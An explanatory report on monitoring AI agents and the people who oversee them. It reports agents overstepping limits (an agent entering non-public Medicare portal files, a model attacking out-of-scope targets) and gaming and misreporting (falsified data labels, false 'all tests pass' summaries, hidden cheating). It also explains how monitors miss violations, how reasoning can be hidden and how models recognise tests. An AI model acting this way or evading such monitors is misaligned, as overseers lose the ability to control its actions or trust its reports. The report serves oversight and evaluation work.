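In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, UK AISI and other organisations argued for preserving the ability to monitor models' chains of thought. They acknowledged that monitors which read chains of thought miss some misbehaviour, as all known methods of oversight do. But they considered the approach promising enough to deserve more research, because people can look for an intention to misbehave when models reason in human language. The Frontier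 Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, later called for standards to measure monitorability and for developers to use it as a key metric when they decide how to build and release models.

OpenAI built a set of tests for this purpose. One model performs a task, and a second model, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Researchers then compare the monitor's answer with a label from a separate grader. There are three kinds of question:

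- Did a change that the testers made, such as adding a hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, on a task that only a few methods can solve?
- Does the output have a certain property, such as code that cheats its tests?

The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor recognises with the share of negative cases it clears. In its simplest form, it is the product of the two. A monitor that recognises 80% of violations and clears 90% of harmless cases scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases.

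OpenAI found that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully on average. But on certain tasks that needed little written reasoning, chains of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could perform as well as a larger one running at low effort and be easier to monitor. The smaller model would need more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

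OpenAI has since released data and code from the tests and added results for earlier models, including o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, so that people can compare versions. Outsiders cannot repeat every test, because some use private or restricted data.

A related measure is controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request, for example by avoiding certain words. Low controllability helps monitoring, since a model that cannot follow such a request probably cannot hide much either. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's report *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that controllability was low.

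### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and disclosed the same day that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The size of the decline in monitorability depended on what the monitor could see.

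| What the monitor sees besides the request | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer chains |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the loss came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap disappeared in several tests, at least for the longer chains. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in one on health questions. In the health test, information added by the testers changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained reasons that seemed independent of that information.

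Comparing chains of equal length helps explain the decline, but the comparison at equal settings should matter more to a company that uses the model, because a monitor can read only what the agent writes at the setting in use. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much shorter chains than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

The improvement in monitoring actions also needs careful interpretation, because only some of it was real. In two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. In another test, Sol scored lower because the monitor flagged harmless sessions. In another, the monitor missed two of Sol's violations, and in yet another, Astra scored better because it hid a violation less skilfully. Someone comparing two versions of a model therefore has to read the cases behind the scores.

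Controllability rose sharply. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed instructions about its chain of thought in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. UK AISI also tested how well the models solve mathematics problems without written reasoning. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes, although UK AISI noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection in tests, Astra did so more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning within unrelated text.

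#### Fewer flags can mean two things

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misconduct.

But a monitor also raises fewer flags when it misses more. If two models each commit 100 violations, and the monitor catches 80% of the first model's but only 40% of the second's, the flags fall from 80 to 40 even though the conduct is the same. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar objection to the parts of OpenAI's evidence that depend on reading Astra's chain of thought, though not to OpenAI's claims about behaviour. Nobody has shown that this is why Astra's count was lower. To rule it out, a developer has to measure the monitor's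 detection rate on the new model before comparing flag counts.

#### What caused the decline

OpenAI links Astra's greater control over its chain of thought to its greater ability to work without one. The company is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause the rise in control, and fairly confident that no grader put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but finds the drop too large for that alone. It lists other possible causes, such as training data with examples of developers monitoring chains of thought.

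It also names an architectural change in which the model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before writing anything. OpenAI believes its limited use of this technique has done minimal damage. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried more about the precedent, fearing that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

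If a model is harder to monitor only because it is more capable, every stronger model will be harder still, and a company should expect its monitor to fail some future retest. If something in the training made the model harder to monitor, the developer may be able to reverse it.

OpenAI expects to lose significant confidence in its monitoring soon if later models decline in the same way. The essay argues that confidence should fall now. The essay's argument is stronger for monitors that read only chains of thought, because the measured loss has already happened. The evidence supports more confidence in monitoring for destructive commands that are plain from the log. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good conduct carries over to new situations, but it did not give a number for that limit.

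### Why training graders should not see the chain of thought

During reinforcement learning, a grader could read the chain of thought and deduct points for any plan to cheat. Suppose that cheating earns one point, honestly admitting failure earns 0.2, and writing a plan to cheat loses one point. An agent that writes down its plan and then cheats scores zero, so training discourages this. But an agent that cheats without writing about it still scores one, more than the honest agent. The penalty can therefore train an agent to stop writing down its plans while it continues to cheat.

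For this reason, OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to its announcement in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. The safest way to follow the rule is to keep the chain of thought out of the graders' input, since it may affect a grader's score even when the grader isn't instructed to judge it.

This separation can fail by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had scored chains of thought during some of the training of models it had already released. It corrected the faulty reward process and found no clear evidence that monitorability had declined. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. That is reassuring, but an effect limited to a few kinds of task could be hard to see in an average. To look for such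 an effect, developers need results from before and after the accident.

Under this rule, the grader cannot see the chain of thought, so it will miss some cheating that only the chain of thought reveals, and will reward it. The developer accepts this to keep a record of reasoning that the model has not been trained to clean up. The developer can help the grader catch more cheating by giving it the agent's actions and the results of tests rerun by a separate program. The developer should be careful about discarding training runs because their reasoning looks suspicious, since this can train the model to clean up its reasoning much as a penalty would.

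Taylor and the other AISI researchers extend the principle to other evidence. They recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources out of training and use them as an independent check. Those sources should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training.

If OpenAI is right that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, then Astra shows that a developer can follow the rule and still lose monitorability.

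### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions this in its chain of thought. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al.) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

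Apollo later tested a near-final version of Astra. At one high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. Without such access, outside testers can lose the most useful baseline.

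The count misses any model that recognises a test without writing that it has. If a new version writes less, its measured awareness may fall while its real awareness rises. A model may also remark on a test and then behave as it would have anyway, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that awareness changed its behaviour. OpenAI therefore distinguishes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how others will grade, reward or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

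A model that believes it is being tested does not always behave better. In simulated security exercises, UK AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside the intended scope and often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their authority. UK AISI is running further experiments to find out how much believing an environment is simulated affects Astra's behaviour.

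#### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without misconduct. If it behaves in tests as it does in use, these runs rule out a misconduct rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If it mentioned the test in 506 of the runs, a cautious tester would exclude them. The remaining 494 rule out only rates above about 0.6% at the same confidence.

That adjustment is modest, but it assumes that the model did not silently recognise the remaining runs as tests. Nobody knows how many it recognised, and if it recognised all of them and changed its behaviour, the clean record is almost no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

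In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra was highly aware of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The 17 failures still show that Astra sometimes falsifies labels even in a test.

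Taylor and colleagues recommend tests that closely resemble real work. To test a monitor, a company can also plant violations in copies of old sessions, where the agent isn't running and so can't react. But those sessions contain the old model's style of reasoning, so a company that changes models also needs live tests of the new one, and should report how often the new model remarked on the tests.

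### A retest schedule

Carlucci and colleagues' study of coding agents includes an ordinary example of a missed retest, which Help Net Security highlights. A model is upgraded, but its system prompt (its standing instructions) stays the same. A written list of triggers for retesting makes such an omission easier to catch. The list below suits the invented company, whose model developer would have to report the changes in training and architecture.

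| Change | What to measure again | What to compare with the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| New model or further training | Detection and false alarms for each kind of violation | Results with chain of thought only, actions only and both |
| New training graders, or graders that saw the chain of thought | Monitorability before and after the affected training | Individual tasks as well as the average |
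| New reasoning setting or length limit | Detection at the setting in daily use | Length of the chains and share of empty ones |
| Architecture that allows more internal reasoning | Tasks the model completes without written reasoning | Their difficulty and possible harm |
| New form of memory, or learning between sessions | Whether people and monitors can read what the agent stores | Conduct on the same tasks before and after it has built up memories |
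| New tools, permissions or subordinate agents | Coverage, and planted violations that use each new tool | The share of actions that reaches the monitor |
| New monitor model, instructions, threshold or filter | All planted cases, through to the person who acts | Old and new monitors on identical sessions |
| Three months without a known change | New planted cases and a random sample of sessions | The latest result and the original one |

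The three-month interval is a judgement call, and a company that updates its agent every week would need a shorter one. The last row protects against changes that nobody reported.

To compare versions fairly, the company should keep the old model available until the retest is over. It should run both models on the same tasks with the same monitor, and use an independent record, such as the state of the code afterwards, to decide what each model did. A better-behaved model may commit too few violations of a given kind to test the monitor, in which case the company would have to extend the test or treat the monitor as untested for that kind. OpenAI does not report results on its outcome tests when there are fewer than three positive cases, but even a monitor that caught all three could still have a true miss rate of 63%.

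Suppose an organisation collects 100 examples each of deleted tests and unauthorised permission changes from the old and new models. Before checking the monitor on these examples, it decided that the monitor must catch at least 90% of the deletions and 65% of the permission changes.

| Violation | Caught with the old model | Caught with the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted tests | 98 of 100 | 97 of 100 | Passes |
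| Permission changes | 72 of 100 | 43 of 100 | Fails |
| Both together | 170 of 200 | 140 of 200 | Hides the difference |

The company can still rely on the monitor to catch deleted tests, but should stop relying on it to catch permission changes. The monitor can stay on, because its alerts about permission changes are still worth reading, but the company can no longer treat the absence of an alert as evidence that no permissions were changed.

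A fall below the minimum is one reason to stop relying on a monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes two conditions that suggest other reasons. A developer would have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities when it works without a chain of thought, and that monitors can detect any dangerous ability that a chain of thought makes possible. If a new model can carry out a harmful task without written reasoning, the lack of an alert from a chain-of-thought monitor no longer shows that the task did not happen, however well the monitor reads text. The same applies if the agent keeps part of its memory in a form that the monitor cannot read.

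When a monitor fails a retest, the company does not always have to replace it. The company could give the monitor the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, or accept the monitorability tax of running a smaller model for longer. OpenAI also found that asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring the resulting reasoning can help. Each remedy needs its own test on new cases.

The company should also keep the first version's results as a fixed baseline. If it accepts any fall of up to five percentage points from one version to the next, five successive falls of four points would lower the detection rate from 85% to 65% even though every version passed.

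## Giving the human reviewer what the job needs

Even if every report from an agent is true and the monitor has passed its latest retest, a human reviewer can catch mistakes that neither reveals, because an agent can do a job badly without breaking a rule or lying about it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research organisation Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an example from a computational biology laboratory, where they observed scientists testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

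One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its result. A monitor looking for dangerous actions would have had nothing to flag. Recognising the mistake took someone who knew why differences between flies matter.

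The reviewer's job is harder when reports are false or monitors miss things, because the reviewer has to notice a problem when everything on the screen suggests there isn't one. The scientists had records of the agent's steps. If they had seen only a summary claiming that the agent had averaged each fly separately, they would have had little reason to doubt the result.

### Knowledge, observation, control and intervention

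Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components. Knowledge means understanding what an agent can do, what its limits are and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing enough of its intermediate steps and assumptions, and being able to interpret them. Control means setting limits in advance, such as which data the agent may open and which actions need a person's approval. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or shutting down the agent, or undoing its work, before the damage grows.

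Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, since a pause button is useless to a reviewer who can't tell when to press it. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided for intervention, and sometimes control, but paid less attention to knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

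Showing people everything doesn't solve this. In an earlier study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The laboratory's lead researcher relied on much less information. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the positions of two leg tips and checked that the lines moved in opposite directions. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

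This check can also miss errors. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1, so an agent that overlooks the difference can attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks plausible. Fieldwork of this kind can't measure how often such failures happen, but it shows what makes a cue useful. A reviewer can read the leg plot in seconds and interpret it using the biology of flies rather than the agent's explanation.

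### How often people miss a silent defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people check a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with an agent whose code the researchers had arranged in advance. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a "silent" defect that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read, edit and run the code, and could question the agent about it.

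They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

| Who or when | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| Beginners (6 people) | 16.7% |
| Intermediate programmers (23) | 39.1% |
| Advanced programmers (7) | 57.1% |
| First round of tasks | 10 of 36 |
| Second round, after participants saw their earlier results | 18 of 35 |
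| Hardest and easiest task | 8% and 75% |
| Task straight after a visible failure | 12 of 24 |
| One correct task later | 1 of 11 |

Programming skill was associated with finding defects, but experience with AI agents was not. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Spending more time may have helped them find defects, but fixing a defect also takes time, so the comparison can't show how much the extra time helped.

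People's confidence barely predicted whether they fixed the defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat better, averaging 4.14 when they fixed it and 3.49 when they didn't. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements were reliable predictors. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers' stated confidence or on eye tracking to find out whether they are catching errors.

The last two rows of the table suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. The evidence is weak because the final row comes from six people, and the detection rate across all tasks was about the same before and after a visible failure.

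*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticizes most controlled research on oversight for using artificial checking tasks, and the same criticism applies to this experiment. Professionals reviewing familiar code might do better. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, far more than a reviewer would see in most jobs, and people may be less watchful when nearly everything they check is correct.

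### Why attention fails

The automation bias that Article 14 warns about leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, for example when a monitor misses a violation. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice despite contrary evidence, for example by relying on a false summary. People can also reject a machine's advice when it is more accurate than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion, so telling reviewers to trust the system less does not always help.

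People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues survey. An agent's explanation can also cause this effect, called anchoring, even when every sentence in it is true, because it draws the reviewer's attention to what the agent treated as important.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Long queues of finished work can discourage reviewers too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. They gave the experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and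 found this ineffective and frustrating.

The experts felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses, focusing on borderline grades, or choosing answers that were easy and pleasant to mark. Choosing easy answers is understandable, but it would leave the hardest ones unchecked. Faas and colleagues wanted to learn how experts experience the work and what would help them, so the workshops provided more evidence about motivation than about error rates.

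Loss of skill takes longer to appear. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at it in the same way, though some of the findings they cite are preliminary. If they are right, reviewers would lose the skill that was associated with finding defects in the coding experiment.

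### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around the first kind of restriction by having someone approve the automated decisions without much thought. The documents that call for meaningful involvement don't define it precisely. They stress the power to override the algorithm, which officials in most high-stakes settings already have.

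Green's main objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, but frequently to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

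He concludes that oversight policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer critics of its algorithm by pointing out that a person has the final say, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, for example, accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing partly because judges remain free to depart from them. If judges don't correct the scores' errors, that freedom offers defendants little protection.

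These rulings are good evidence that institutions use human discretion to justify algorithms. They don't show that the courts would otherwise have banned the scores. Some overrides may reflect a judge's own view of acceptable risk rather than an inability to spot errors, although that would not excuse harsher treatment of Black defendants. Most of Green's evidence concerns people who judge a single prediction. A reviewer of an agent has to assess a series of actions, which is probably harder, but they can also run tests and undo changes.

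Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

### Conditions under which oversight can work

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of the 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, agree that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control. They argue that it can nevertheless work if an organisation provides the right conditions, of which three concern monitoring and two concern intervention. The invented company's reviewer, who should notice that an agent has deleted two failing tests, would need all five:

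- *Information availability.* The reviewer can get a list of the tests as they stood before and after the session.
- *Information detection.* The screen shows the missing tests prominently instead of burying them among hundreds of other changes.
- *Information interpretation.* The reviewer understands that deleting a failing test can hide a bug.
- *Oversight capability.* The reviewer has the permissions, skill and willingness to reject the change.
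- *Intervention feasibility.* The company can still block or reverse the change at an acceptable cost.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell faulty work from sound work from the amount of evidence they require before objecting. If a reviewer challenges a share *H* of faulty work and a share *F* of sound work, their ability, or sensitivity, is

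*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

where *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A *d′* of zero means that the reviewer can't tell the two apart. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Faulty work challenged | Sound work challenged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 40% | 5% | 1.4 |
| The same reviewer, told to be more suspicious | 70% | 19% | 1.4 |
| The same reviewer, with better evidence | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
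| False summaries that look exactly like true ones | 5% | 5% | 0 |

A warning about automation bias may only make a reviewer object more readily. The reviewer then catches more faulty work but also challenges nearly four times as much sound work. Better evidence helps them tell the two apart. In the last row, suspicion alone doesn't help, because the reviewer would challenge true and false summaries equally often.

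The disagreement with Green is therefore mostly about whether organisations can and will meet these conditions, and only tests of their actual reviewers can settle that. Langer and colleagues likewise conclude that oversight becomes effective only through repeated evaluation and adjustment. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework as a planning template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that each of two overseers might leave a decision to the other. The template can therefore expose weaknesses in a plan, but this case does not show that reviewers working under such a plan catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be impossible for some systems of many interacting agents.

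### Designing for overseers who fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that people who design AI oversight should assume that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He borrows from democratic theory the idea that citizens have better reason to trust a government whose elections, courts and separated powers guard against bad officials.

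Laux distinguishes overseers by when they can affect a decision. A first-degree overseer can change the decision before it takes effect, like a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's diagnosis. A second-degree overseer can only correct it afterwards, like an auditor or an appeals body. At the invented company, the engineer who approves a code change is a first-degree overseer, and a colleague who later audits a sample of approved changes is a second-degree one. Laux derives six design principles for these roles.

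| Principle | What it requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that overseers are competent and effective | People may disagree about what counts as a good outcome, for example on fairness |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of auditors, so that they don't come to depend on one client | New auditors know the system less well |
| Collective decisions | Several people, ideally with different backgrounds | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
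| Limited competence of institutions | Divided powers, with overseers who check each other | Power may pass from a more expert body to a less expert one |
| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals, and consequences for overseers who fail | People need to know how the oversight failed |
| Transparency | Publication of how overseers work, how well they perform and whether AI assists them | Information is of little use if the public can't understand it |

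Laux designed the principles mainly for public institutions and based them on a draft of the AI Act. He predicted their effects by reasoning and did not test those predictions.

#### Three reviewers and one false summary

Group decisions seem like an obvious way to reduce a reviewer's mistakes. Laux suggests adding a third person to the AI Act's two-person check on face matches if the check is meant to increase competence, because pooling the judgements of only two people almost never improves accuracy. The invented company could likewise have three engineers vote on each code change and follow the majority.

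The vote helps with mistakes that reviewers can see. If each engineer independently challenges 80% of them, a majority will challenge about 90%.

Now suppose that all three engineers read only the agent's summary, "All tests pass", which is false but looks like any true summary. Each engineer challenges 5% of such summaries at random. A majority then challenges only 0.7% of them, so three reviewers do worse than one. If the company let any single objection stop a change, the engineers would stop 14% of the changes with false summaries, but also 14% of those with true ones. No voting rule can solve this, because the engineers see nothing that distinguishes a true summary from a false one.

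The company could give one of the three an independent record of the tests, which would let her spot 90% of the deletions. Under majority voting, she would still need a colleague to agree, and colleagues who haven't seen the record rarely will, so the group would stop only about 9% of the changes with false summaries. If she can block a change on her own when the record contradicts the summary, the figure rises to at least 90%. Showing the record to her colleagues before they vote might also work. Group decisions therefore guard against this failure only if at least one member has separate evidence and the decision rule lets that evidence determine the outcome. An auditor who later reads the same summary would be no better able to spot the deletions than the original three.

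### Setting up the review

The company can apply these findings in six steps. The evidence for some steps is indirect, so the company should measure whether they work for its own reviewers.

1. *Choose the reviewer.* Knowledge of the work itself should count for more than experience with AI agents. The reviewer also shouldn't have a deadline or bonus that depends on approving the change, which may be hard to arrange in a small team. Experts are expensive, and even the advanced programmers in the coding experiment left 43% of silent defects in place. Reviewers should regularly do some of the work without an agent to keep up their skills. This costs output, and nobody knows how much practice is enough.

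2. *Grant authority and time.* Passi and Singh advise organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records and demand a rerun, and to treat this as part of people's jobs. If a careful review takes 10.8 minutes, one person who reviews for six hours a day can handle roughly 165 sessions a week. Covering all 10,000 would take about 60 people, so the company has to choose which sessions deserve a full review. Authority on paper is also worth little if managers penalise the people who use it.

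3. *Supply evidence that does not come from the system.* For code, this could be a test run on a clean copy. For the fruit flies, it was a fact about how they walk. Someone has to build and maintain these sources, and they cover only the failures that somebody anticipated. The leg plot would not have revealed labels that were wrong by one frame.

4. *Require a judgement before showing the system's explanation.* The reviewer sees the original request, the change and the independent evidence, then records a verdict with a reason. Only after that does the screen show the agent's explanation and the monitor's score. The reviewer may change the verdict, but the company keeps both versions and can see how often the explanation changed someone's mind. This takes longer, and some complex changes are hard to follow without any explanation. In those cases the company could show a plain list of what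 changed and withhold the agent's reasons. A hurried reviewer may still write "looks fine" just to reach the next screen.

5. *Insert known errors.* Planted cases can test the reviewer as well as the monitor. The company puts them in the reviewer's ordinary queue, whether or not the monitor would have flagged them, and tells the reviewer the result soon afterwards. With one planted session in every 20, a full-time reviewer would see about 33 in four weeks. If they caught 20, their estimated detection rate would be 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 75%. Participants in the coding experiment did better after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of that, and the experiment did not test whether regular planted errors keep people alert. The planted sessions use about 5% of the reviewer's time. Reviewers may also learn to recognise them, or dismiss a real problem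 as another test, so they should treat every error as real until someone tells them otherwise.

6. *Rehearse the stop.* Without warning, the company asks whoever is on duty to halt an agent in a test environment, revoke its credentials and restore the last safe version, and times each action. Some drills should take place at night or when the usual expert is away. Some should also start with an ambiguous alert, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run in June 2026 but saw no need to. Drills interrupt other work, and they may reveal that stopping halfway through a task, such as moving a database, does damage of its own. A drill that begins with an alert can't show whether anyone would notice a failure that raised none.

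## Checking developers' reports from outside

An organisation can choose its reviewers well, test them with planted errors and rehearse a shutdown, but a regulator or customer usually learns about this from the organisation itself. Outsiders who want to rely on its reports need ways to check them for more than lies.

### How a true report can mislead

Suppose the invented company tells its regulator, "In the second quarter, our monitoring found two unauthorised actions by the coding agent, and we reversed both." That statement may be true and still be incomplete. The company may have found a third action in May and held it back until it finished investigating. It may count only actions inside its own systems and leave out one that affected a customer. Its lawyers may have cut a sentence about a week in which the monitor was offline, without marking the cut. Or the monitor may have missed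 40 other actions, in which case the company doesn't know how incomplete its own report is.

The regulator can expose a delay by asking when each action happened, when staff learned of it and when they reported it. It can also ask for the rule that decides which incidents count, to see what the company leaves out, and for a list of what the company's lawyers cut and why. If the monitor failed, none of these requests helps because the company has nothing to hand over, so the regulator needs a record that somebody else keeps.

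### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence of events.

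| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the break-in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing past evaluation and training runs |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
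| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the impact as "low" and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day because it starts from 18 June, the date in the United States.

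The 83 days have two causes. For up to 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. For at least 29 more days it had a record of the incident but had not told the agency. A deadline of 15 days from discovery, like California's for critical safety incidents, would not have limited the first 54 days. If the break-in had fallen under such a deadline and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the report would have been due by 27 August.

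OpenAI's public reporting was also selective, though for a stated reason. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and six incident reports. The Medicare case did not appear to be among them, as Tom's Hardware points out. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". Waiting can be sensible, because publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Even so, anyone who took the six reports for a full list would have missed a break-in at a government agency. Publishing the number of Slow Track cases would correct that impression without revealing any weakness.

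The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, acknowledged that the notice also went to an inbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes. The government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained that OpenAI's report had not been timely, complete or properly addressed, but government sources thought the company had probably not broken Australian law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the company's protocols had not been good enough.

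OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia's staff checked the portal's own logs for anything the agent had done that the email left out. Few recipients of a developer's report have a separate record to check it against.

### When a false report pays

A company that is tempted to file a false report can weigh what it would gain against the penalty it expects. False reporting does not pay when

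*i × d × P > G*

where *i* is the chance that an authority inspects, *d* is the chance that an inspection detects the falsehood, *P* is the penalty and *G* is the gain.

California's law on frontier developers caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Suppose a large developer could keep a $400,000 contract by making a false statement about its monitoring.

| Chance of inspection | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does the false statement pay? |
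|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | $100,000 | Yes |
| 20% | 100% | $200,000 | Yes |
| 60% | 80% | $480,000 | No |
| 100% | 50% | $500,000 | No |

Inspections won't deter this company if they are rare or detect little. Even if the chances of inspection and detection were both 100%, a single $1 million penalty would not deter a false statement worth more than $1 million. The penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which take in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If the gain were $5 million and the chances were 20% and 50%, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million.

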